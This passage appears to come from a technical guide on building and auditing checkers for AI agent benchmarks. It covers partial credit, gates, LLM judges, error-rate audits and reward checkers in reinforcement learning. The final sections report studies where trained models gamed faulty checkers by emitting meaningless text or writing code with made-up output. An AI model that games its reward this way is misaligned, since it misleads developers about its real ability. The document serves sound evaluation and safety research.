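Requiring every check to pass suits work that someone will use as delivered, but it gives little information about agents that rarely finish a task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 large programming tasks. Four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

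Separate points also help a developer find the problem. In the tax task, Milsom's agent tended to produce the report and then fail to upload it, which a single "fail" would have hidden.

TheAgentCompany tries to reward both progress and completion in one number:

```
score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every check passed, otherwise 0)
```

In Xu and colleagues' example, an agent that earns four of eight points scores 25%. Under this formula, the incomplete tax summary would score 30% and the misnamed one 45%.

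The combined score is hard to interpret. The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a combined score of 39.3%. We can calculate from these figures that it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete, which is more informative than the combined score. The Inspect Evals version reports completion and progress separately, so readers don't have to do this calculation.

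#### How points can hide a serious error

Unusable work can get a high weighted score. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, 101 tasks in which agents build financial models. An agent that submits the input workbook unchanged generally scores around 50%, because many of the criteria concern structure and formatting. Getting all the answers right carries about 10% of the weight when every criterion applies, so an otherwise perfect workbook with wrong answers could score about 90%. A workbook must therefore have correct answers to pass, whatever its score.

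Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, tested for this problem in *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had coding models write 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. They then corrupted the most important number in the deliverable for each of 38 tasks. No checker failed the corrupted deliverable. Thirteen detected the error but averaged it with other items, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The other 25 still gave full marks.

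Shi and colleagues recommend using the key facts as gates and also keeping the scores for individual items. A gate would have fixed the 13 diluted scores. For the other 25, the developer would first have to add a check that detects when the number is wrong.

#### What gates are for

*Agents' Last Exam* includes a task in which the agent writes instructions for a milling machine. The checker compares the simulated part with the correct shape:

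```
score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm)
      + 0.30 × (share of the surface within 2.0 mm)
```

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives a score of zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, no matter how closely the shape matches the target.

Gates can also stop an agent from getting credit for doing nothing. *Anchor* (2026) has tasks in which an agent must repair a broken plan. An agent that leaves the plan untouched passes some of the checks, because it has changed nothing it shouldn't have. A gate therefore sets the score to zero if the original fault remains.

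The objection to gates is that they also deny credit for real progress. In an example from *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, an agent that had to add an item to a diagram put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the drawing. A rule from an earlier benchmark would give this attempt zero because it failed a critical check. To avoid this, *PPT-Eval* gives critical checks extra weight but still awards partial credit.

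*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows how much progress a gate can hide. Four models made 1,600 attempts at simulated banking tasks, in which failing a mandatory requirement sets the score to zero. Only 130 attempts (8%) received partial credit, and the rest scored either zero or full marks. Of the 399 attempts that scored zero on tasks without follow-up instructions, 173 reached the right decision but did not complete the required actions, and 212 got both wrong.

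A zero is reasonable if the score measures whether a bank could rely on the work. For example, all 41 attempts in which an agent made a payment without the right approval scored zero. But someone trying to improve an agent needs to know that it often makes the right decision and then doesn't carry it out, so Bank-World keeps the verdict on each criterion.

#### Capping the score

ExpertCrowd-SWE also uses a milder penalty called a blocker, which limits the score without setting it to zero:

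```
any gate fails:       score = 0
any blocker fails:    score = the points earned, up to a cap such as 60%
otherwise:            score = the points earned
```

The gates cover conditions that a project's maintainer would never give up for any other benefit, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. Blockers cover essential properties of the requested change. Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates in only 14 of the 100 tasks.

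Gates are best used sparingly because they also magnify the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects the tax summary's column names, the file loses 10% of the score under weighted points, but the whole score if that check is a gate. A gate should therefore test a requirement that is essential, stated in the task text and easy for a program to check reliably.

For the tax summary, the four amounts are good candidates for gates. The file name is a gate only if a misnamed file is useless to the recipient.

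### Where programs stop and an LLM judge begins

A program can grade any requirement that the developer can define precisely. Suppose the tax task also asks the agent to send the client a message with the total and a plain-English explanation of why dividends fell. A program can check that the message went to the right client and that the amount in a "Total" line is £84,250. A person or an LLM judge needs to assess whether the explanation is clear and fits the records.

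Shi and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Professionals first list the requirements that good work must satisfy. The developers then write a program for each one that code can grade accurately and leave the rest to a judge. Before they use a new program, they run it on a faulty deliverable to confirm that the score falls.

A judge gave three identical copies of one deliverable scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas a program gave all three the same score. On another task, the judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for it had left out the charts. With the charts included, the memo scored 0.98. Developers therefore need to check what input the judge receives as well as how it scores.

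Scale AI reports that its programs also passed 99.5% of the items that its judge passed. This suggests that converting items to code caused few new rejections. It doesn't show that the programs catch bad work, since a program that passed everything would score 100% on this measure.

#### Using both on the same requirement

Benchmarks differ widely in how much they rely on LLM judges. LLM judges decide 0.85% of the total weight in ExpertCrowd-SWE but 109 of the 129 criteria in MBABench-2.0. Some benchmarks check the same requirement with both a program and a judge, and how they combine the two results affects which errors remain.

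TheAgentCompany uses an LLM judge in 51 of its 175 tasks, mostly for simple extraction and classification. It searches for keywords first and calls the judge only if that search fails. The judge can therefore accept correct work that the keyword search rejected, but it can't catch wrong work that happens to contain the keywords. In Bank-World's tasks without follow-up instructions, a failed program check overrides the judge, so the check can reject wrong work that the judge accepted but can't restore correct work that the judge rejected.

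The second arrangement is better for facts a program can establish, such as whether a payment went through. The first is better when the program's rule is known to be too narrow, as keyword searches often are.

#### Testing the judge in MBABench-2.0

In MBABench-2.0, fixed rules grade 20 criteria, including whether the answers are right. An LLM judge grades the other 109, such as whether row labels are clear. Some of the judge's criteria sound mechanical but allow too many layouts for a simple rule to check. For example, a unit may be one to three cells away from the number it describes.

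Poeltl and colleagues tested the judge on each of its 109 criteria separately. For each one, they prepared a workbook that clearly satisfied it and another in which the task's author had planted a violation. The judge graded all 218 workbooks three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. The researchers also compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 12 real submissions.

MBABench-2.0 counts a flagged violation as a "positive", so its "false positive" is good work that the judge rejected, which is a false negative in the terms used here. The table describes the errors in words to avoid confusion:

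| | Prepared workbooks (654 verdicts) | Real submissions (1,152 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Satisfied criteria that the judge rejected | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Violations that the judge missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The judge was less accurate on real work, where it missed about one violation in nine. The 12 submissions came from four agents, so these rates may not hold for other agents. In both tests the judge was more likely to miss a violation than to reject a satisfied criterion.

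Rare wrongful rejections add up across criteria, as they do in tables where every cell must match. If the rejections are independent, a perfect workbook has only about a 13.5% chance of passing all 109 criteria. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a workbook one to three violations at each of four levels of importance, as long as its answers are right. They calculate that a perfect workbook then passes 94.6% of the time.

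Workbooks with real faults can also pass, because of the allowance or because the judge misses violations. Poeltl and colleagues therefore describe their pass rates, the highest of which is 16%, as upper limits on the share of acceptable workbooks. A developer who can move more criteria from the judge to reliable fixed rules can use a smaller allowance.

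## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A developer can find many of a checker's faults before any agent runs by testing the checker on files whose correct verdicts are known. These tests show which mistakes the checker can make, but not how often it makes them on agents' real work. To estimate the error rate, people have to label a sample of that work.

### Testing the checker on files with known verdicts

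The earlier functions `read_table` and `read_amount` combine into a complete checker for the tax summary:

```python
EXPECTED = {"Income": "61400.00", "Gains": "14350.00",
            "Dividends": "8500.00", "Total": "84250.00"}

def check_summary(path):
    try:
        rows = read_table(path)
    except (OSError, ValueError, csv.Error) as error:
        return f"cannot read file: {error}"
    found = {}
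    for row in rows:
        item = row["item"].strip()
        if item in found:
            return f"repeated row: {item}"
        found[item] = read_amount(row["amount"])
    if set(found) != set(EXPECTED):
        return "missing or extra rows"
    for item, expected in EXPECTED.items():
        if found[item] is None:
            return f"cannot read amount: {item}"
        number, currency = found[item]
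        if currency != "GBP":
            return f"wrong currency: {item}"
        if abs(number - Decimal(expected)) > Decimal("0.01"):
            return f"wrong amount: {item}"
    return "pass"
```

Each test file below is a copy of the reference with one kind of change. The reason for a failure matters as much as the verdict, because a checker that rejected everything would give the right verdict on every faulty file.

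| Test file | Should | `check_summary` returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | pass |
| Total in the first row | Pass | pass |
| Amount column first, with its header | Pass | pass |
| Amounts written as "£84,250" | Pass | pass |
| Spaces after commas, Windows line endings | Pass | pass |
| A space after each quoted amount | Pass | cannot read file |
| Semicolons between cells | Pass | cannot read file |
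| Amounts written as "84250 GBP" | Pass | cannot read amount: Income |
| Only Dividends changed, to 8000.00 | Fail | wrong amount: Dividends |
| Total 2p too high | Fail | wrong amount: Total |
| No Gains row | Fail | missing or extra rows |
| Names under Amount, amounts under Item | Fail | missing or extra rows |
| Dollar signs before the amounts | Fail | wrong currency: Income |
| Empty file | Fail | cannot read file: empty file |
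| Header but no rows | Fail | missing or extra rows |
| Two Dividends rows, 8000.00 and 8500.00 | Fail | repeated row: Dividends |

The checker rejects all eight faulty files, but also three harmless variants. Two of these fail because of known gaps: `read_table` doesn't handle semicolons, and `read_amount` doesn't handle "GBP". The third has a space after the quotation marks, and turning off the CSV reader's strict mode fixes it. The whole table is worth running again after any such change.

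The last two files catch common programming mistakes. A checker that only looks for mismatches in the submitted rows will pass a file without rows. One that stores the rows in a Python dictionary without checking for repeated names keeps only the last amount for each name, so an agent could list several guesses for a name and pass if the last one is right.

The test data also have to make each error visible. If the client's income and gains were equal, a file that swapped them would still be correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a program that checks agents' tools against their documentation. The program missed 33 faults planted in real tools, mostly because no test input exposed them. A missing rule was the cause in only two cases.

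#### What planted errors add

Testing a checker only on correct solutions doesn't show whether it rejects wrong ones. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 72 tasks in which agents program the rules of video games. Every checker had to accept two different correct programs and reject both a naive program and a set of "mutants", each of which lacked one required ability.

To see what the mutants contributed, the researchers tested checkers that they had written without mutants for 36 of the tasks. These checkers accepted 127 of 666 mutants (19%) because of 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. But adding the missing checks changed only three real outcomes, all from pass to fail, across 18 combinations of model and agent software. As with the damaged outputs in HPCAgent-Bench, the share of planted errors that a checker accepts is not its false-positive rate.

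#### Testing the whole system

An empty run should go through the same steps as a real one, because the fault may lie outside the comparison. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault in a system built around τ-bench. τ-bench's grading function replays the reference solution to work out the expected database, and it leaves the result in place afterwards. τ-bench's own software never reads the database again, so its scores are right. Chen's software graded the run a second time after the conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

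Chen recommends testing for this kind of fault by checking that grading the same run twice gives the same verdict, that the order of grading doesn't affect the verdicts, and that grading leaves the agent's work unchanged.

### Asking language models to look for faults

Test files cover only the faults the developer thought of. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which asks a language model to find contradictions among the task text, the reference solution, the checker's code and the description of the computing environment.

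In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task required answers in SMILES, a notation that describes molecules as text, but the checker searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Another task's instructions named one data file, but the reference solution read a different one. Several rounds of expert review had missed both defects.

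Those 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, so they can't show how many it misses. For that, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently found 24 problems:

| | Exact matches with the 24 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 (54.2%) |
| Five models together | 20 (83.3%) |

The five audits cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. They produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or matters of opinion, so someone has to sort through them. The sorting can be worthwhile. The experts had overlooked that one reference solution drops two samples that the task text never mentions, and all five models flagged it.

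BenchGuard is a good way to find contradictions before release, but a list of defects doesn't show how many deliverables the checker will misjudge.

### Auditing a sample of real runs

Suppose the checker has graded 1,000 tax summaries and passed 400. The developer picks 100 passes and 100 failures at random, mixes them, and has people label each file as right or wrong. The labellers see the task text, the client's records and the file, but not the checker's verdict, which might sway them. Ideally two people label every file, and a third settles disagreements.

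| | Checker passed | Checker failed |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 400 | 600 |
| Audited | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts in the audit | 2 | 15 |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in all | 8 | 90 |

The false-negative rate is the share of *correct* files that the checker rejects. About 392 of the passes and 90 of the failures are correct, so the rate is 90 / 482, or 18.7%, not 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong files that pass, which is 8 / 518, or 1.5%.

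Both estimates are rough. For 15 wrong verdicts out of 100, the 95% interval (Wilson's method) is 9% to 23%, which puts the false-negative rate between about 12% and 26%. The same method puts the false-positive rate between about 0.4% and 5%. These calculations vary one number at a time, whereas the bootstrap accounts for all the uncertainty together by resampling the audited files many times and recalculating both rates each time.

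#### Why reading failures isn't enough

Reviewing only the failures can't uncover false positives, because the checker passed those answers. Such a review can only raise scores, as the hand review of CORE-Bench did.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. This is strong evidence of false negatives, but the 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because models failed them. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and tests that are too lenient would mostly be in the part that OpenAI didn't examine. The post recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken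 too.

Choosing difficult cases distorts the rates in the same way. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in chatbots' answers. After one neutral follow-up question, 67% of its flags were right in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Both figures are approximate because another language model judged which flags were right. Hard cases are useful for finding faults, but the developer needs a random sample to estimate how common those faults are.

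Audits like this are still unusual. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance.

### A checker audit for web agents

In *Back to Basics* (2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues tested their checkers on known cases and audited them on real runs, with very different results. Their benchmark, MiniWeb, has 369 tasks on 65 simulated websites. Programs called verifiers grade each run from a log of the requests the websites received. An LLM judge also grades the run, using the log and screenshots.

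For the first test, the researchers took 183 recordings of people doing the tasks correctly. For each one, they made a near miss by cutting the recording off before the last required step, and added an empty run. The verifiers were right in 98.9% of the 549 cases. They passed every complete recording, rejected every empty run and wrongly accepted six near misses.

But that test couldn't reveal false negatives in the verifiers, because the researchers had left out the 119 recordings that the verifiers rejected. Some of these were out of date or incomplete, but leaving them all out guaranteed that every remaining recording would pass.

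The audit used real runs by ten agents. A person labelled 120 of 3,759 runs without seeing either grader's verdict. The sample included a large share of the runs on which the graders disagreed:

| Graders' verdicts | All runs | Audited | Judge right | Verifiers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
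| Only the verifiers pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

The last row contains a mistake. When two graders disagree on a pass or fail, exactly one is right, so 7 and 19 should add up to 24, but they add up to 26. The group is small, so the error barely affects the totals.

After weighting each group by its size, Pham-Dinh and colleagues estimated that the verifiers were 88.9% accurate and the judge 92.2%, but the intervals around these estimates overlap widely. A second human labeler agreed with the first on 93.2% of the runs that both felt able to label, so the human labels also contain some errors.

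The paper's table implies that the verifiers rejected about 24% of the correct runs and accepted about 1% of the wrong ones, though the paper doesn't separate these two kinds of error. As a result, the verifiers passed 35% of all runs when about 45% were correct.

More than half of those false negatives come from three runs that both graders failed and the person passed. Each stands for about 75 runs in the full set. Allowing for chance in that group alone, the false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. Comparing the two automatic graders with each other would have missed these errors, because both gave the same wrong verdict.

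The audit found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary step, including one that let an agent join a meeting without the passcode. The researchers fixed these and later corrected other verifiers, so the final version may be more accurate, but they didn't repeat the audit to confirm this.

### What zero errors in 50 cases shows

If people audit 50 of the checker's passes and find no mistakes, the true error rate among passes could still be several per cent. If the error rate is e, the chance of finding no mistakes in 50 independent cases is (1 − e)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when e is 5.8%, so the audit rules out rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. When an audit finds no mistakes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

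| Audited cases, no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An error rate should include only cases where the checker could have made that error. If an audit covers 50 files but only ten are wrong, the checker had ten chances to produce a false positive. If it produced none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is 26%. The cases also need to be independent. Fifty files from one agent that always writes amounts the same way are weak evidence of how the checker treats other formats.

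The MiniWeb audit checked 30 of the 1,235 runs that both graders passed, and all 30 were right. The true error rate in that group could still be 9.5%, or about 117 runs. The verifiers' false-positive rate would then be about 6% instead of 1%.

### Correcting a pass rate for the checker's errors

Let p be the share of deliverables that are correct, FN the false-negative rate and FP the false-positive rate. The checker passes most of the correct ones and a few of the wrong ones:

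```
observed pass rate = p × (1 − FN) + (1 − p) × FP
```

With FN at 10% and FP at 2%, this gives:

| True pass rate | Correct work passed | Wrong work passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 1.0% | 46.0% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

For a weak agent, the two errors nearly cancel out. As agents improve, there is more correct work to reject and less wrong work to accept, so false negatives outnumber false positives. Even a perfect agent can't score above 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below FP / (FN + FP), which is 16.7% here, and too low when it is above.

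Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

```
observed = FP + p × (1 − FN − FP)

p = (observed − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)
```

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. An observed rate of 72.4% becomes (0.724 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 80%. If the observed rate is below FP, the result is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a comparison of reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero.

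The corrected figure is only as good as the audit behind it. Lee and colleagues derive its approximate variance, where n is the number of graded deliverables, and c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong ones in the audit:

```
            observed × (1 − observed) / n
          + p² × FN × (1 − FN) / c
          + (1 − p)² × FP × (1 − FP) / w
variance = ---------------------------------
                  (1 − FN − FP)²
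```

Suppose the 72.4% comes from 500 tasks, and the audit covered 100 correct and 100 wrong deliverables. The corrected rate is 80%, give or take 7 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-negative rate. Auditing another 100 correct deliverables would cut the margin to about 6 points, while auditing another 100 wrong ones would hardly change it. For weak agents, auditing wrong deliverables can help more. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten of each kind before deciding how to divide the rest.

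### When formatting habits reverse a ranking

The correction assumes that the error rates from the audit apply to the agent in question. They may not, because agents write their answers differently. Suppose agent A often uses a format that the checker can't read and agent B seldom does, and there are no false positives:

| | True pass rate | False-negative rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
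| Agent A | 80% | 15% | 68.0% |
| Agent B | 72% | 2% | 70.6% |

The checker ranks the worse agent first. Applying the same correction to both agents' scores can't fix this, because it leaves them in the same order. The developer needs a separate false-negative rate for each agent, which requires auditing enough of each agent's work.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. For one LLM judge grading biology questions, 1 − FN − FP was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting a biology comparison with shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the weaker model. A judge with a value as low as 0.09 is barely better than guessing, so a reliable program should be far less sensitive to this problem.

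MiniWeb's results suggest that grading errors also vary between agents. Based on the two graders' disagreements, switching from the verifiers to the judge would raise one agent's score by 1.4 percentage points and two others' by 6.8.

Agent behavior unrelated to formatting can have the same effect. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined τ-bench's airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark. τ-bench grades a run only if the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. The benchmark graded 51% of that agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures, whereas it graded 98% of the other agent's runs.

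Liu graded the missing runs from saved records. The general agent's pass rate on database tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that a run passes by leaving the database unchanged, so not all of it is evidence of skill. But 23 of the missing runs had made a change that the task required. Reporting the share of runs that were graded would have revealed the problem at once.

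### Saving outputs and re-grading after a fix

Fixing a checker changes what a score means. If a developer adds support for "84250 GBP" but uses the new version only on new agents, older agents that wrote amounts that way stay at a disadvantage. To compare agents fairly, the developer should save every deliverable and re-grade them all. The developer also needs to keep the task text, the client's records and anything else the checker reads, as WebArena-Verified does with its network logs. The checker should write its results separately from these files. In 68% of the airline records that Liu examined, the leaderboard had stored the grader's actions as the agent's.

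Fixing a grader can change the agents' ranking even when the fix affects every agent. After finding the fault in the grading software, Chen re-graded 4,320 saved runs, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 points, and the first-place agent dropped to third. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), switching to a grader from a different model family raised scores by about 11.5 points without changing the ranking, but comparing an old score with a new one would still have shown an improvement that never happened.

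Re-grading can go wrong too. Liu re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer versions of its code:

| Tasks | What had changed | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the grading code | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions |
| Telecom | The code didn't recognise the agent's name in four files, so it replayed them in the wrong mode | Those scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

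The telecom scores were wrong, but the program still printed them as normal results. To guard against this, a developer can list every verdict that changed and read a sample of the changes in each direction before publishing the new scores. Chen also confirmed that replaying the saved runs reproduced all 33,402 original tool responses exactly.

Liu recommends recording the version of the checker and the task data with every score. A leaderboard that can't re-grade its old entries should list them separately, as τ²-bench does with results from before version 2.0.

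## Which error costs more: ranking agents, judging risk, approving work and training

A developer who knows a checker's error rates still has to decide which error matters more. Strict checkers tend to have more false negatives and tolerant ones more false positives, so the better choice depends on what each error costs:

```
expected cost per deliverable = p × FN × cost(FN) + (1 − p) × FP × cost(FP)
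```

As before, p is the share of correct deliverables. The developer calculates the cost for each checker and picks the checker with the lower cost.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to write tax summaries. Its strict checker rejects 15% of correct files and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A tolerant checker rejects 3% and accepts 6%. Each wrongly rejected file costs £10 in staff time.

| Correct files (p) | Cost of a wrong file that passes | Strict checker | Tolerant checker | Cheaper |
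|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £100 | £1.25 | £3.15 | Strict |
| 90% | £100 | £1.45 | £0.87 | Tolerant |
| 50% | £10 | £0.80 | £0.45 | Tolerant |
| 90% | £500 | £1.85 | £3.27 | Strict |

A better agent favours the tolerant checker, and more expensive mistakes favour the strict one.

A rough estimate of the two costs can be enough to choose a checker. With these error rates, the tolerant checker has the lower expected cost if a false positive costs less than 2.4 × p / (1 − p) times as much as a false negative, where p is the share of files that are correct. When 90% of files are correct, the limit is 21.6 times, so a firm that puts the ratio somewhere between 3 and 10 can choose the tolerant checker.

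### Ranking agents

Checker errors harm a ranking more when their rates differ between agents. If the rates are the same for every agent, the checker usually still ranks them in the right order. The strict checker above would shrink a 10-point gap between two agents to 8.4 points, so the developer would need more tasks to detect it.

Rule-based checkers may produce more false negatives when they grade stronger models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used rule-based checker on mathematical answers from several models. On average, it accepted 92% of the correct answers from the stronger reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. The researchers attribute this to complex questions that only strong models solve and whose answers are hard to match.

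This can put a weaker agent first, just as differences in formatting habits can. For a ranking, a checker with slightly more errors spread evenly is better than one with fewer errors that fall mainly on one agent.

Comparing scores from different checkers is even riskier. In Xin's audit, individual checkers accepted anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers in scientific notation.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

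Some tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. In these tests, a false negative makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a company adds safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts. If a model succeeds in 25% of attempts but the checker misses 30% of those successes, the model scores 17.5% and the company doesn't add the safeguards.

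Repeating the test helps only if the errors are random. If the checker had an independent 30% chance of missing each success, it would miss five in a row only 0.2% of the time. But if the model always writes its result in a format that the checker can't parse, the checker will reject all five.

A tolerant checker is therefore the safer choice, provided that people read the runs it passes, which will be few if the capability is rare. A false positive could lead to unnecessary restrictions, but a reader can catch it first. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than experiments on capability tests. But if false negatives do increase with ability, a strict checker would underestimate the most capable models most.

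The roles reverse when a pass means that the model behaved safely, for example by refusing a harmful request. A false positive then hides the risk.

### Approving work for use

A firm that uses every file that passes needs to know what share of those files are wrong. If an agent produces 1,000 tax summaries and half are correct, the tolerant checker passes 485 correct files and 30 wrong ones, so 5.8% of the files it approves are wrong. The strict checker passes 425 correct files and 5 wrong ones, so 1.2% of its approved files are wrong. If the agent gets 90% of the summaries right, only 0.7% of the files that the tolerant checker approves are wrong.

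Even a strict check misses errors it doesn't test for. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train an agent to edit Excel workbooks and warn that wrong formulas or unintended edits can affect later decisions. They recommend human review and a log of the agent's edits before anyone relies on its work.

### Rewarding a model in training

Checkers also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program reinforces its successful attempts. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version has four steps:

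1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker scores each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

If all the answers to a question get the same score, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question. A checker can cause this by rejecting every correct answer or accepting every wrong one.

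#### What false negatives do to learning

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers, and as many as 22% on the hardest dataset.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those confirmed 199. The paper's abstract describes this as 38% of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected answers. It is therefore not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects.

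These rejections removed useful practice. At one point in training, the checker found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, while the language models that labeled the answers found none for 35%. On the other 15% of questions, the model being trained had found a correct answer but got no credit for it.

Both teams then added a small language model to re-examine rejected answers during training. The table gives average scores on mathematical benchmarks. The teams used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

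| Second check and model trained | Rules only | With second check | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' hybrid, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% | 25.7% |
| TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% | 6% |
| TinyV, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% | 6% |

Nearly all of the gain in the second row comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to grade. The score rose by 10 points on that benchmark and changed by −1.2 to +1.0 points on the other three. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. For a plain number such as a tax total, a better parser may be enough.

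#### Random errors and errors that a model can exploit

Random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the model improves if 1 − FN − FP is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The same quantity appears in the correction for pass rates. The paper's experiments on Python tasks agreed with this result.

Training budgets are limited, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi compare two of the runs in which 1 − FN − FP was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 with a perfect checker.

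Real checkers make errors in patterns, which a model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect checker:

| Fault | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Improves more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers within a percentage of the reference | Stops improving too early |
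| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

One model learned to answer in Chinese because of the first fault. Because of the last, the models learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the working that had led to correct answers.

The second fault was a numeric tolerance that was too wide. The researchers tried 10% and 100%, far more than a tax summary should allow. By about step 50 of 500, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so getting closer to the reference earned the model little extra reward. When they halved the range by accepting errors on only one side of the reference, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the final results were worse.

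During training, the model changes what it writes in response to the checker, so the false-positive rate can rise from almost nothing to nearly 100%. The cost formula is therefore unreliable for training if the developer uses a rate measured before training began.

#### Do models exploit real checkers?

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to re-examine rejected answers, which made it more accurate at grading a fixed set of answers. But when they used it to train another model, the reward rose sharply after about 450 rounds while a separate judge, GPT-4o, found that true performance was falling. The trained model had learned to submit single symbols or meaningless text. This didn't happen with the rule-based checker.

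Program checks can fail this way too, not just language models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately weakened program checks while recording its true score with an exact checker. Training against one check that accepted too much lowered the true score in every repeat of the experiment, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

Other false positives do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied programming tasks whose tests let some faulty code through. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tasks, and the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that researchers still disagree about how often training amplifies such errors. Amplification seems to depend on whether the model can find the fault in the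 check and trigger it repeatedly.

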